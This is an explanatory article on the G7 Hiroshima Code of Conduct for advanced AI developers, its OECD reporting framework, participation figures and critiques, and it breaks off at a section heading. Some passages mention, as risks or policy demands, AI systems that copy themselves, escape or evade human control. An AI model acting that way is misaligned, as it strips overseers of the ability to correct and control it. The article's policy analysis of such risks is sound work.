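# How effective is the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for AI developers? Assessments and criticism

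## What the Code asks of AI developers and how they report on it

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Code) is a list of 11 actions that the Group of Seven (G7) issued on 30 October 2023. The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The Code is meant for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems and covers subjects ranging from testing and security to public reporting and research. Adoption is voluntary. Since February 2025, organisations that adopt the Code can describe how they apply it by answering a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, which publishes the answers.

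### Origin of the Code

G7 leaders discussed AI at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when tools such as ChatGPT were spreading quickly and governments were under pressure to respond. The leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported from the final communiqué. The process would deal with issues from copyright to disinformation, and its name came to be used for the whole programme.

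In September 2023, G7 ministers welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The report laid the groundwork for the G7's 11 guiding principles and the Code, both issued on 30 October. The Code expands the 11 principles into more detailed guidance. G7 leaders welcomed both texts in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to applying the Code.

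On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers combined four elements into a Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists them as the OECD report, the guiding principles, the Code and "project-based cooperation", which includes joint work against disinformation. The ministers also extended the guiding principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI and added a twelfth on responsible use, but the Code still applied only to developers. In their G7 statement of December 2023, they promised a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code and a proposal for monitoring tools to help those organisations "stay accountable".

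Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, took over the work on monitoring. On 15 March, G7 ministers meeting in Trento adopted a declaration with an annex titled *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. In the annex, they promised to introduce tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code, with support from the OECD. They wanted to foster accountability and to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct".

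A G7 working group then called on the OECD to develop the mechanism. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD tested a draft between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutes and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing. The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

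In May 2024, Japan sought support beyond the G7 by launching a Friends Group of governments that back the process. The group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation.

### The 11 actions

The G7 numbers the actions from 1 to 11 without sorting them. By subject they fall into three groups, although some of them overlap.

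Five actions concern the management of risk inside the organisation. Action 1 is the longest. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the life of a system, using both internal and independent external testing. One method the G7 names is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also lists the risks that deserve attention:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
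- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

Action 2 continues this work after release. Developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and might, for example, offer rewards to outsiders who report weaknesses. Under action 5, they should write governance and risk management policies, disclose them, keep them up to date and train staff in them. Under action 6, they should invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The G7 singles out model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training,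 because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Action 11 covers the data that goes into a system, with measures for data quality, personal data and intellectual property, including copyright.

Four actions concern openness. Under action 3, developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate. They should also issue a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and red-teaming results. Action 4 covers sharing information on incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments, civil society and academia, while protecting intellectual property. Action 7 calls for watermarks or similar techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content, "where technically feasible". Under action 10, developers should help write international technical standards and use them where appropriate.

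The remaining two actions set social aims. Under action 8, developers should prioritize research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks. Under action 9, they should prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education, and should support digital literacy.

In addition to the list, the G7 considers it unacceptable to build or use advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or criminals, are particularly harmful to people or communities, or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights.

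The verbs in the Code vary in strength. In most places the G7 writes that organisations "should" do something. Organisations "are encouraged to" reward outside testers, manage data quality and work on technical standards. In a few passages they "commit to" an action, such as devoting attention to the risks under action 1 or investing in tools that reduce risk. The word "must" occurs once, in a sentence about states' duties under human rights law.

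The G7 describes the whole text as "voluntary guidance" and calls on organisations to follow it in proportion to the risks, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It calls the Code a living document, open to revision, and accepts that different jurisdictions may implement the actions in different ways. Universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse the Code as well as companies. The systems it covers are "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", a description by example and without a technical threshold. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications.)

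### The reporting framework

According to the OECD's original portal, the *G7 reporting framework* page, the framework is meant to make measures against risk transparent and comparable, and to help identify and spread good practice. Organisations take part through the following steps.

Under the OECD's rules, an organisation may submit a report only if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the first reporting cycle, that organisations that deploy AI systems built by others may also submit reports. The framework is therefore open to a wider range of organisations than the Code, which the G7 wrote for developers.

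The organisation then answers 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* labels each section with the numbers of the actions it relates to.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the organisation tests a system before it leaves development |
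| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it limits access to model weights |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it publishes the capabilities and limitations of its systems |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether and how it trains staff in risk management |
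| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What research it pursues to reduce environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Whether it supports digital literacy programmes |

Some of the 39 questions have several parts. One on information security, for example, has five, ranging from the assessment of cybersecurity risks to the detection of insider threats. Organisations answer in free text, except for a yes-or-no question on whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. There is no page limit or prescribed format, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and each organisation decides whether to write about particular models, company-wide practices, or both. The OECD advises organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary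 data. When they submit their answers, they confirm that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge.

The OECD Secretariat checks only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that links and other supporting materials open. Under the OECD's rules, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) described the same limit twelve days after the launch, and the OECD repeats it in the questions and answers for the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD reserves the right to ask an organisation for additional information that it will not publish, or for a further submission between reporting periods.

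The OECD then publishes the full report on its website under the organisation's name. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire also appear, with their logos, on a list the OECD calls the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand. Being listed is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or a certification that it complies with the Code.

The first reports were due by 15 April 2025, and the OECD has accepted others on a rolling basis since. The OECD wrote in its launch announcement that organisations "are welcome to update their reports annually", but its rules require them to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. It may remove an organisation from the list for failing to do so, for being ineligible, or for ignoring a request for a further submission. It may also remove one that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its own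 report, although the rules do not make anyone responsible for looking for such cases.

### Five terms

Much of the argument about the Code depends on five terms that are easy to confuse. The Code is *voluntary* because each organisation decides whether to adopt it. *Enforcement* means that someone with authority imposes a consequence when an organisation breaks a rule. *Verification* means that someone other than the company checks whether its claims are true. *Comparability* means that readers can use the reports to compare one company's practices with another's. *Accountability* requires more than any of these alone, because outsiders must be able to learn what a company did, judge it against a standard and attach a consequence.

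A company can meet one of these conditions and miss the next. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answers the question of how it tests a system before release only by pointing to a section of its website. That satisfies the OECD's rule that every question needs an answer, and the website may well hold a full account, but the answer itself contains nothing to compare with another company's testing. Anthropic is more specific about staff training, stating that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards. Readers can compare that with another developer's practice, but nobody at the OECD checks whether the training takes place.

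Verifying a company's report would not settle whether it follows the Code, either. Action 5 asks for staff training but does not say how often. If an auditor found that half of a company's staff had skipped a yearly course described in its report, the auditor could hold the company to its own statement but hardly to the Code. The only penalty in the OECD's rules would be removal from the list.

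## Is the wording precise enough to judge a company by?

Critics argue that the Code is too vague to hold anyone to. They say a standard guides conduct only if people can tell when someone has broken it. The Code sets no thresholds and requires no particular methods or results, so a company can hardly break it.

The claim about guidance is too strong. A developer that wants to act responsibly can learn from a text even if nobody could hold it to that text. For example, the list of risks in action 1 might prompt a small company to test whether its model can copy itself. Laws also use open terms, such as the "reasonable care" that drivers owe other people, but courts have worked out over many cases what that means. No court or regulator interprets the Code, so its terms remain undefined. Vagueness is therefore a bigger problem for outsiders who want to judge a company than for a company looking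 for advice.

The claim about missing thresholds is mostly right. The eight-page G7 text gives no figure for computing power, testing time or acceptable risk. It uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" more than a dozen times without specifying who decides what is appropriate. A few passages are more specific. Data on the origin of AI-generated content, for example, should identify the model or service that produced it. And if a company released a major new model without the transparency report that action 3 calls for, anyone could see that it had fallen short. But it would be much harder to settle whether a published report contained the "meaningful information" that the same action requires.

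### The CSIS study and its requests

Two legal scholars in Japan, Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, compared the Code with AI rules and policies across the G7 and found a large overlap. In *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, they call the Code a "comprehensive road map" and value it as "common guidance" that could bring those rules closer together. Yet they conclude that it "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". The journal version, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), is slightly milder, stating that the lack of specificity "currently limits its practical utility".

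Microsoft, which reports under the Code, funded the CSIS report. That funding does not easily explain the criticism, since many of the report's proposals would add to developers' duties. A greater limitation is that the report bases its judgement on comparing documents, and both of its versions appeared before any company had published a report under the Code.

Critics say the Code does not precisely define "advanced AI systems". They suspect that the G7 left the term open so that the Code could keep up with the technology, but a developer cannot tell from the text whether its own model qualifies. Possible tests include the computation used in training, the size and quality of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output a system handles.

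They also ask for additions that go well beyond definitions. Documents from 2026 show how far the G7 and the OECD have responded. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May. A day later, the G7 digital ministers (2026) commended it in a declaration that also dealt with risk assessment and terminology. In October, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a G7 chair's statement on the most capable models said that members still needed a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents.

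| Request | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary, such as a glossary | Partly met. G7 ministers endorsed common terms for degrees of AI openness, but the Code has no glossary. |
| Test for which systems are "advanced" | Unmet. Version 2.0 sorts organisations by role and not by the capability of their systems. |
| Fuller list of risks, with systems classed by potential harm | Unmet. Ministers promised talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. |
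| Standard format for transparency reports | Largely met by the OECD questionnaire, although it does not require a separate report on each model. |
| Standard format for sharing incidents | Unmet. The G7 was still discussing a common approach in October. |
| Certification of high-risk systems | Unmet. An OECD listing certifies nothing. |
| Repeated audits | Unmet. The OECD does not assess the substance of reports. |
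| Redress for people harmed, possibly with a lighter burden of proof | Unmet. The Code has no such provision, and the ministers' 2026 declaration does not add one. |
| Rules for governments' own use of AI | Barely met. The declaration mentions procurement guidelines, mainly as a way to speed up adoption. |
| Extension to deployers and users | Partly met. Deployers can report, but the Code still addresses developers. |

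Some of these requests are not about precision. Redress and rules for governments would widen the Code's scope, and redress would probably need national legislation. The omissions that matter for judging a company are the test for advanced systems, the classification of risks and the audits. The G7 and the OECD have made more progress on how organisations report and who may take part.

### Two testing programmes under the same clause

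The wording of Action 1 leaves much room for interpretation. It calls for internal and independent external testing that is "diverse" and combines several methods. It also says developers should test in secure environments at several points, especially before release, and keep records.

A developer might bring in outside specialists in biology and cybersecurity and give them two months with a version of the model that has no safety filters. They would test it during training, before release and after each major update, and also try to get around the public version's filters. The developer would postpone the launch until it had fixed the most serious problems, then publish the methods and results.

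Another developer asks two employees and a freelance consultant to test its finished chatbot for one afternoon a month before launch, one a week before and one just after. Working on the company's secure network, they enter a ready-made list of harmful questions and then improvise some of their own. The chatbot refuses nearly all of them. The developer files a two-page memo and announces that internal and external red-teaming found no unreasonable risks.

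This testing programme is feeble, but it is hard to find a sentence in action 1 that it breaks. It has internal and external testers, more than one method, three checkpoints and a written record. A critic could object that one consultant does not make the testing "diverse", or that someone on the company's payroll is not "independent", but the G7 defines neither word. The developer can also ignore self-replication, because organisations commit to consider the listed risks only "as appropriate". Weak testing even makes the rest of action 1 easier to satisfy, because developers should address the risks they have identified, and this one has identified almost none.

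The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a matching commitment on outside testing. It concerns "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Four of these are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. In the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these conditions for testing before a model goes on the market:

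- Independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of such a search.
- The evaluators have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models.
- They receive adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures.
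- They have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.
- The developer does not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

The token programme would fail under this wording because it lasted three afternoons instead of the required 20 business days, gave testers only the filtered chatbot, and left out loss of control. The thorough programme would probably pass if it covered manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

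The EU text is not fully precise either. "Adequate" access is open to dispute, and the 20 days are an example, not a strict minimum. But a company that allowed only three afternoons would have to explain why it departed so far from a stated norm. Outsiders can also use the norm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, compared the external testing of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, with these provisions. Anyone who tried the same with action 1 would first have to decide how much testing is enough.

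The comparison is somewhat unfair to the G7. The EU's code is also voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that it is meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. The code's drafters worked within one legal system, had at least 40 pages for safety and security alone, and wrote for what the European Commission describes as a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

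### The case for open wording

The G7 needed wording that governments with very different approaches to AI regulation could accept. In 2023 the EU was completing a binding AI law and Canada had a bill before parliament, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter or sector-specific rules. The Code was ready within six months of the Hiroshima summit and lets each jurisdiction implement it in its own way. To set a fixed testing period or a threshold for advanced systems, the members would have had to settle questions on which their own laws differed or did not yet exist. A more exact text might have been possible, but it would have been harder to agree on.

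The wording has also aged fairly well. 春夏冬 reports that G7 ministers, meeting in October 2026, discussed cyberattacks, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The 2023 text already names cyber capabilities and these weapons, and its passage on models that copy themselves or train other models partly covers loss of control. The OECD has extended the questionnaire to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and adapted it for small firms, without any amendment to the Code.

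The drawback of this flexibility is that a single undefined standard has to cover very different organisations. Those that pledged to report under version 2.0 include OpenAI and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School, and it is hard to see what such a standard could require of all of them. Version 2.0 partly addresses this by giving developers and deployers different questions, but it does not specify how much testing is enough for either.

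The code needs only some of its open wording to stay adaptable. The phrase "such as red-teaming" helps keep the code from going out of date by leaving room for methods that nobody had invented in 2023. But "as appropriate", placed before the list of risks, lets a company choose which risks to examine without giving a reason. The G7 could keep the choice of method open and still ask developers to name their outside testers, state how much time and access they had, and explain why they skipped any listed risk. Those requirements would not tie anyone to a particular technology or to one country's law. Samwald and colleagues similarly call for "state-of-the-art" methods, a standard that rises as the field advances but still lets an assessor compare a company's methods with the best available.

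In a statement to G7 leaders in June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process as "critical progress" but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It called for "clear red lines" against AI that violates human rights, and for an obligation to terminate systems that evade human control. CAIDP joined the process's Partners' Community, a group of supporting organisations, later that year.

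Much of CAIDP's objection is to the Code's voluntary status, which better drafting would not change, but some of it concerns the text. The G7's passage on unacceptable uses of AI names no prohibited system or practice. The Code also does not mention human oversight or a person's ability to contest an AI decision, both of which CAIDP wants as standards for any system that affects people's rights. CAIDP's red lines would need careful drafting too. Governments and companies often disagree about whether a technology violates human rights, so a ban on technologies that do, without further detail, would leave much of the same uncertainty.

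## Does a voluntary code without penalties change what companies do?

Some critics argue that clearer wording would achieve little if companies could ignore the Code without consequence. They say that no company has to join, that a company loses nothing by staying out, and that the companies that most need checking have the least reason to take part. If all of this is true, the Code attracts mainly organisations that already behave well, and their reports describe what they would have done anyway.

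Joining is voluntary. The record of which companies have reported helps show whether staying out has consequences and whether the companies that stay out are the ones that most need checking. It cannot show that the Code changed anyone's conduct, because nobody knows what a company would have done without it. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether the process encouraged changes to their internal policies, but they give no figures for the answers.

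### Who has reported

When the reporting framework opened in February 2025, 13 companies had promised to use it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Digital Policy Alert, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*). All 13 kept the promise. Twelve were among the 19 organisations whose reports were online by early May 2025, and Amazon's followed in October.

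Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reports by late November 2025. Japanese organisations had submitted nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two apiece, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had a single report each. Eighteen of the 24 organisations were large, with at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized, and three had fewer than ten employees. The Indian IT company Infosys reported at the end of December, bringing the first-round total on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page to 25.

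By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports from 44 organisations. Of the 35 reports from 2026, 16 came from organisations that had reported the year before and 19 from newcomers.

| Home country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
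| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japan, which started the Hiroshima AI Process, had the most reports in the first round. Encouragement from a government may therefore matter a good deal, even without penalties, although it has not worked everywhere: Italy led the G7 while the OECD was developing the framework, and no Italian organisation has reported. (The United Kingdom's zero is slightly misleading, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but Google reports from the United States.)

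Most of the newcomers are not the kind of developer the G7 wrote the Code for. They include a freelance marketplace, a legal research company and the Paris transport operator RATP. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, is an exception.

Some early participants have also let their reports lapse. Nine of the first 25 organisations had missed the OECD's 12-month deadline and had no second report online by 30 November 2026. Amazon was only a month late, while SoftBank's report was more than 19 months old. A few may have submitted answers that the OECD had not yet published, and TELUS Digital's parent company did report again. The OECD kept all nine old reports online.

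Pledges to use version 2.0 have been less reliable than those the 13 companies made in 2025. At the launch in May 2026, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report and encouraged them to do so by 1 September so that it could use their answers in its next review. About 20 had a report online by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that did not. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported without having been on the list.

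Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped to develop the reporting framework had reported by the time of Bogen and colleagues' study. The others probably saw too little benefit in reporting, or too little risk in staying out. Lack of awareness cannot explain their absence, because they knew the framework well.

### Organisations that cannot take part

Some organisations have not reported because the OECD does not accept reports from their countries. Bogen and colleagues identified 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima AI Process through the Friends Group but whose companies could not report: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The researchers were unsure about Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which might qualify through the EU's adherence to the OECD's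 Recommendation on AI.

The restriction still appears to apply. The OECD kept the requirement for an eligible home jurisdiction in its rules for the version 2.0 pilot, and none of the 60 reports comes from the 13 countries. However, the list of excluded countries may have changed, because Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD and the Friends Group has grown since the study.

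This limit on who can report weakens the Code's claim to global reach, but it is weak evidence of whether voluntary rules work, because a company in Nairobi that is not allowed to report has not chosen to avoid scrutiny. The behavior of leading developers when they are free to choose is a better test.

### Which leading developers stay out

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight leading AI companies on 35 indicators, including whether they had reported under the Hiroshima framework. The Institute treats participation as a sign of commitment to transparency because publication "creates reputational stakes and enables external scrutiny". The grading sheets list a "substantive submission" for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

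The OECD's rules probably exclude Chinese companies, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI. The Institute notes that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, but that cannot fully explain why they have not reported, since organisations from India, Israel and South Korea, which are also outside the G7, have done so.

The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), added the French developer Mistral, which had not reported either. At the end of November, the OECD's list still included no report from Mistral, Meta or xAI. The table shows the six assessed companies from G7 countries, their overall safety grades and their positions on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

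| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D+ | No | Declined |
| xAI | F | No | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| Mistral | F | No | Signed |

The three companies that reported have the three best grades, which fits the claim that the companies most in need of checking don't report. Hiroshima reporting is only one of 37 indicators in the 2026 edition, so it can hardly explain the gap in grades by itself. But the grades are based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so a company that publishes little will tend to score badly even if its internal practices are sound. The Institute also campaigns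 for stricter control of AI, although a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades.

The last column of the table is harder for defenders of the Code to explain. Mistral and xAI signed all or part of the EU's code, which is also voluntary, but neither has reported under the Hiroshima framework. The most likely reason is that the EU's code helps companies comply with a law that applies to them anyway, so staying out puts them at a disadvantage. The comparison is imperfect because signing a code takes less immediate work than answering a long questionnaire. Meta also declined to sign the EU's code despite the law.

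### What happens to voluntary pledges

Companies that take part in voluntary schemes may still abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

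None of this breaches the Code, which does not ask anyone to pause. The pledges came from the companies' own safety policies, and a pause could cost a developer far more than publishing a policy or training staff. The retreat therefore suggests that voluntary pledges in general are weakest where they conflict most with commercial interests. Three of the four companies also report under the Code.

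Another voluntary pledge has had better results. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026 had signed, and all of them except Mistral and Z.ai had published a framework by June 2026. The promise was specific enough for outsiders to check who had kept it, which may have helped. Regulation may also have helped, since the Institute links a recent round of fuller frameworks to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU.

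### Reputation, customers and industry support

Defenders of the Code reply that a company can have good reasons to take part without the threat of a fine. Bogen and colleagues describe several. A report can improve a company's reputation with consumers, civil society and potential employees, and business customers can use it to judge a supplier's risk controls. Writing the report can also help the company, because staff have to work out who is responsible for what and gather scattered policies, and may notice gaps as they do so. This is the most direct way the framework could change conduct, and it could happen even if nobody outside the company reads the report.

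The participation record gives this defence some support. All 13 companies that made a promise in 2025 kept it, and 16 of the first 25 organisations returned for a second round, so they presumably found the exercise worth the effort.

However, reputational pressure works only if people notice which companies have not reported. About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey of the AI community had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, and the general public is unlikely to know more. Buyers could create a stronger incentive. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large corporate users of AI consider treating a meaningful report as an advantage in procurement, partnerships or funding. For example, if a health ministry gave extra points to bidders that had reported, a supplier that had not could lose a contract. But this is only a recommendation, and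 it implies that the present incentives are too weak.

Industry groups support the framework partly because it is voluntary. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) calls it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance, used "at the discretion of individual organizations". The group also wants rules that work across borders, which would help companies operating in several countries. Salesforce similarly argues, in a July 2026 article listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, that the framework reduces fragmentation. Such support makes participation more likely, but it does not show that participants have changed their behaviour, and a business group has little reason to endorse a scheme that would force them to.

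### Soft law in contracts, courts and statutes

A more ambitious defence is that the Code could gain legal force indirectly. It is what lawyers call "soft law", meaning rules that are not legally binding but still influence people's decisions. In the CSIS report, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe three ways this could happen. A customer could write the Code into a contract, so that ignoring it becomes a breach. A court could consult it when deciding whether a developer is liable for harm. Or a legislature could include its content in a statute.

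The Code could matter in court if someone harmed by an AI system sued the developer for negligence, because the judge would have to decide what a careful developer would have done. The claimant could cite the Code as evidence that governments and the industry's leading companies expect testing before release. That could be persuasive if the developer did no testing at all, even if it had never adopted the Code. It would help the claimant much less if the developer had done a little testing, because the wording of action 1 is open-ended. Habuka and Socol de la Osa cite no contract or ruling that relied on the Code, which was months old when they wrote.

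Their expectations about legislation are easier to check. In 2024 they saw openings in several places, including Canada, Japan and the EU.

- **Canada.** They thought the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act could turn the Code's principles into enforceable rules. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.
- **Japan.** The governing party had proposed a law with seven duties for developers of powerful models, and the Code could have guided its application. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 mainly promotes research and use, and has no penalties for companies. Japan had already put the Hiroshima principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, but those are voluntary too.
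- **European Union.** They hoped that the codes of practice under the AI Act would refer to the Code or adopt some of its content. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does cover many of the same subjects, such as outside testing and incident reports. That overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the EU had proposed the AI Act two years before the Code existed and both texts draw on ideas that were already common among AI experts.

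The clearest case so far of the Code's principles entering national policy is a document that is also voluntary. The soft-law argument is still a prediction about what the Code might do, though three years is too short to rule it out because courts and legislatures are slow.

### What binding laws add

Unlike the Code, two American state laws penalize developers that don't comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The Code also calls for sharing information on incidents, but sets no deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, California allows 15 days from discovery and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general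 can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The laws are narrower than the Code, however. They count only four kinds of event as critical, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, whereas the Code also deals with bias, privacy and disinformation.

Anthropic's incident reporting is an early sign that the laws affect what companies put in place. In November 2025, seven months after Anthropic had reported under the Code, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework at the company for reporting serious incidents. By June 2026, Anthropic had published procedures for detecting such incidents, assembling a response team and notifying authorities within the legal deadlines, which it explicitly tied to California and EU law. OpenAI, which had also reported under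 the Code, told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. A law does not guarantee good internal policy, but California law now requires OpenAI to report critical incidents regardless of its own policy.

### Political support in 2026

In a May 2026 declaration, the G7's digital ministers continued to back the voluntary approach, calling the revised reporting framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" and welcoming "significantly broader private sector engagement". The number and variety of reports support the claim of broader engagement, but some developers have not submitted reports.

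G7 leaders showed less interest at their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They adopted nine declarations, but none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders concentrated on child protection, supply chains, infrastructure and incident sharing. The omission does not necessarily mean that they rejected the process, since G7 leaders often leave technical programmes to ministers. But Meta and Mistral sent executives to the summit, and the leaders could have publicly asked them to report.

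After the G7 summit in Évian, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged governments to accept a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led body that would set AI standards in cooperation with other democracies. Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) sets two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part along with the companies, and the standards must be enforceable, because with voluntary compliance the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

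Wheeler does not discuss the Code, and he is concerned more with competition and access to computing power than with safety testing. His argument still applies to it, because his examples come from the G7's own field of activity. In 1989 the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that fall short. His other example is Basel III, a set of rules on bank capital that national regulators enforce. (Wheeler credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee, which wrote those rules, after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bank governors had founded it in 1974.)

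Political conditions in the summer of 2026 did not favour such a plan. Tanner and colleagues note that a US executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government access to new models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, while the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. The Financial Action Task Force is a less demanding model, since its standards are not a treaty either. Countries take them seriously because assessors examine each country's record and banks become wary of countries on the blacklist. A similar arrangement for AI would need an assessor to examine companies' practices, and it would need customers or investors to act on the findings.

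## Do the published reports hold companies to account?

The published reports hold companies to account only to a limited extent. Outsiders can learn a good deal from them about how companies organise their work on AI risk, but can rarely judge how well the companies do that work. A company that gives vague answers faces almost no consequence.

### What the OECD learned from the first 20 reports

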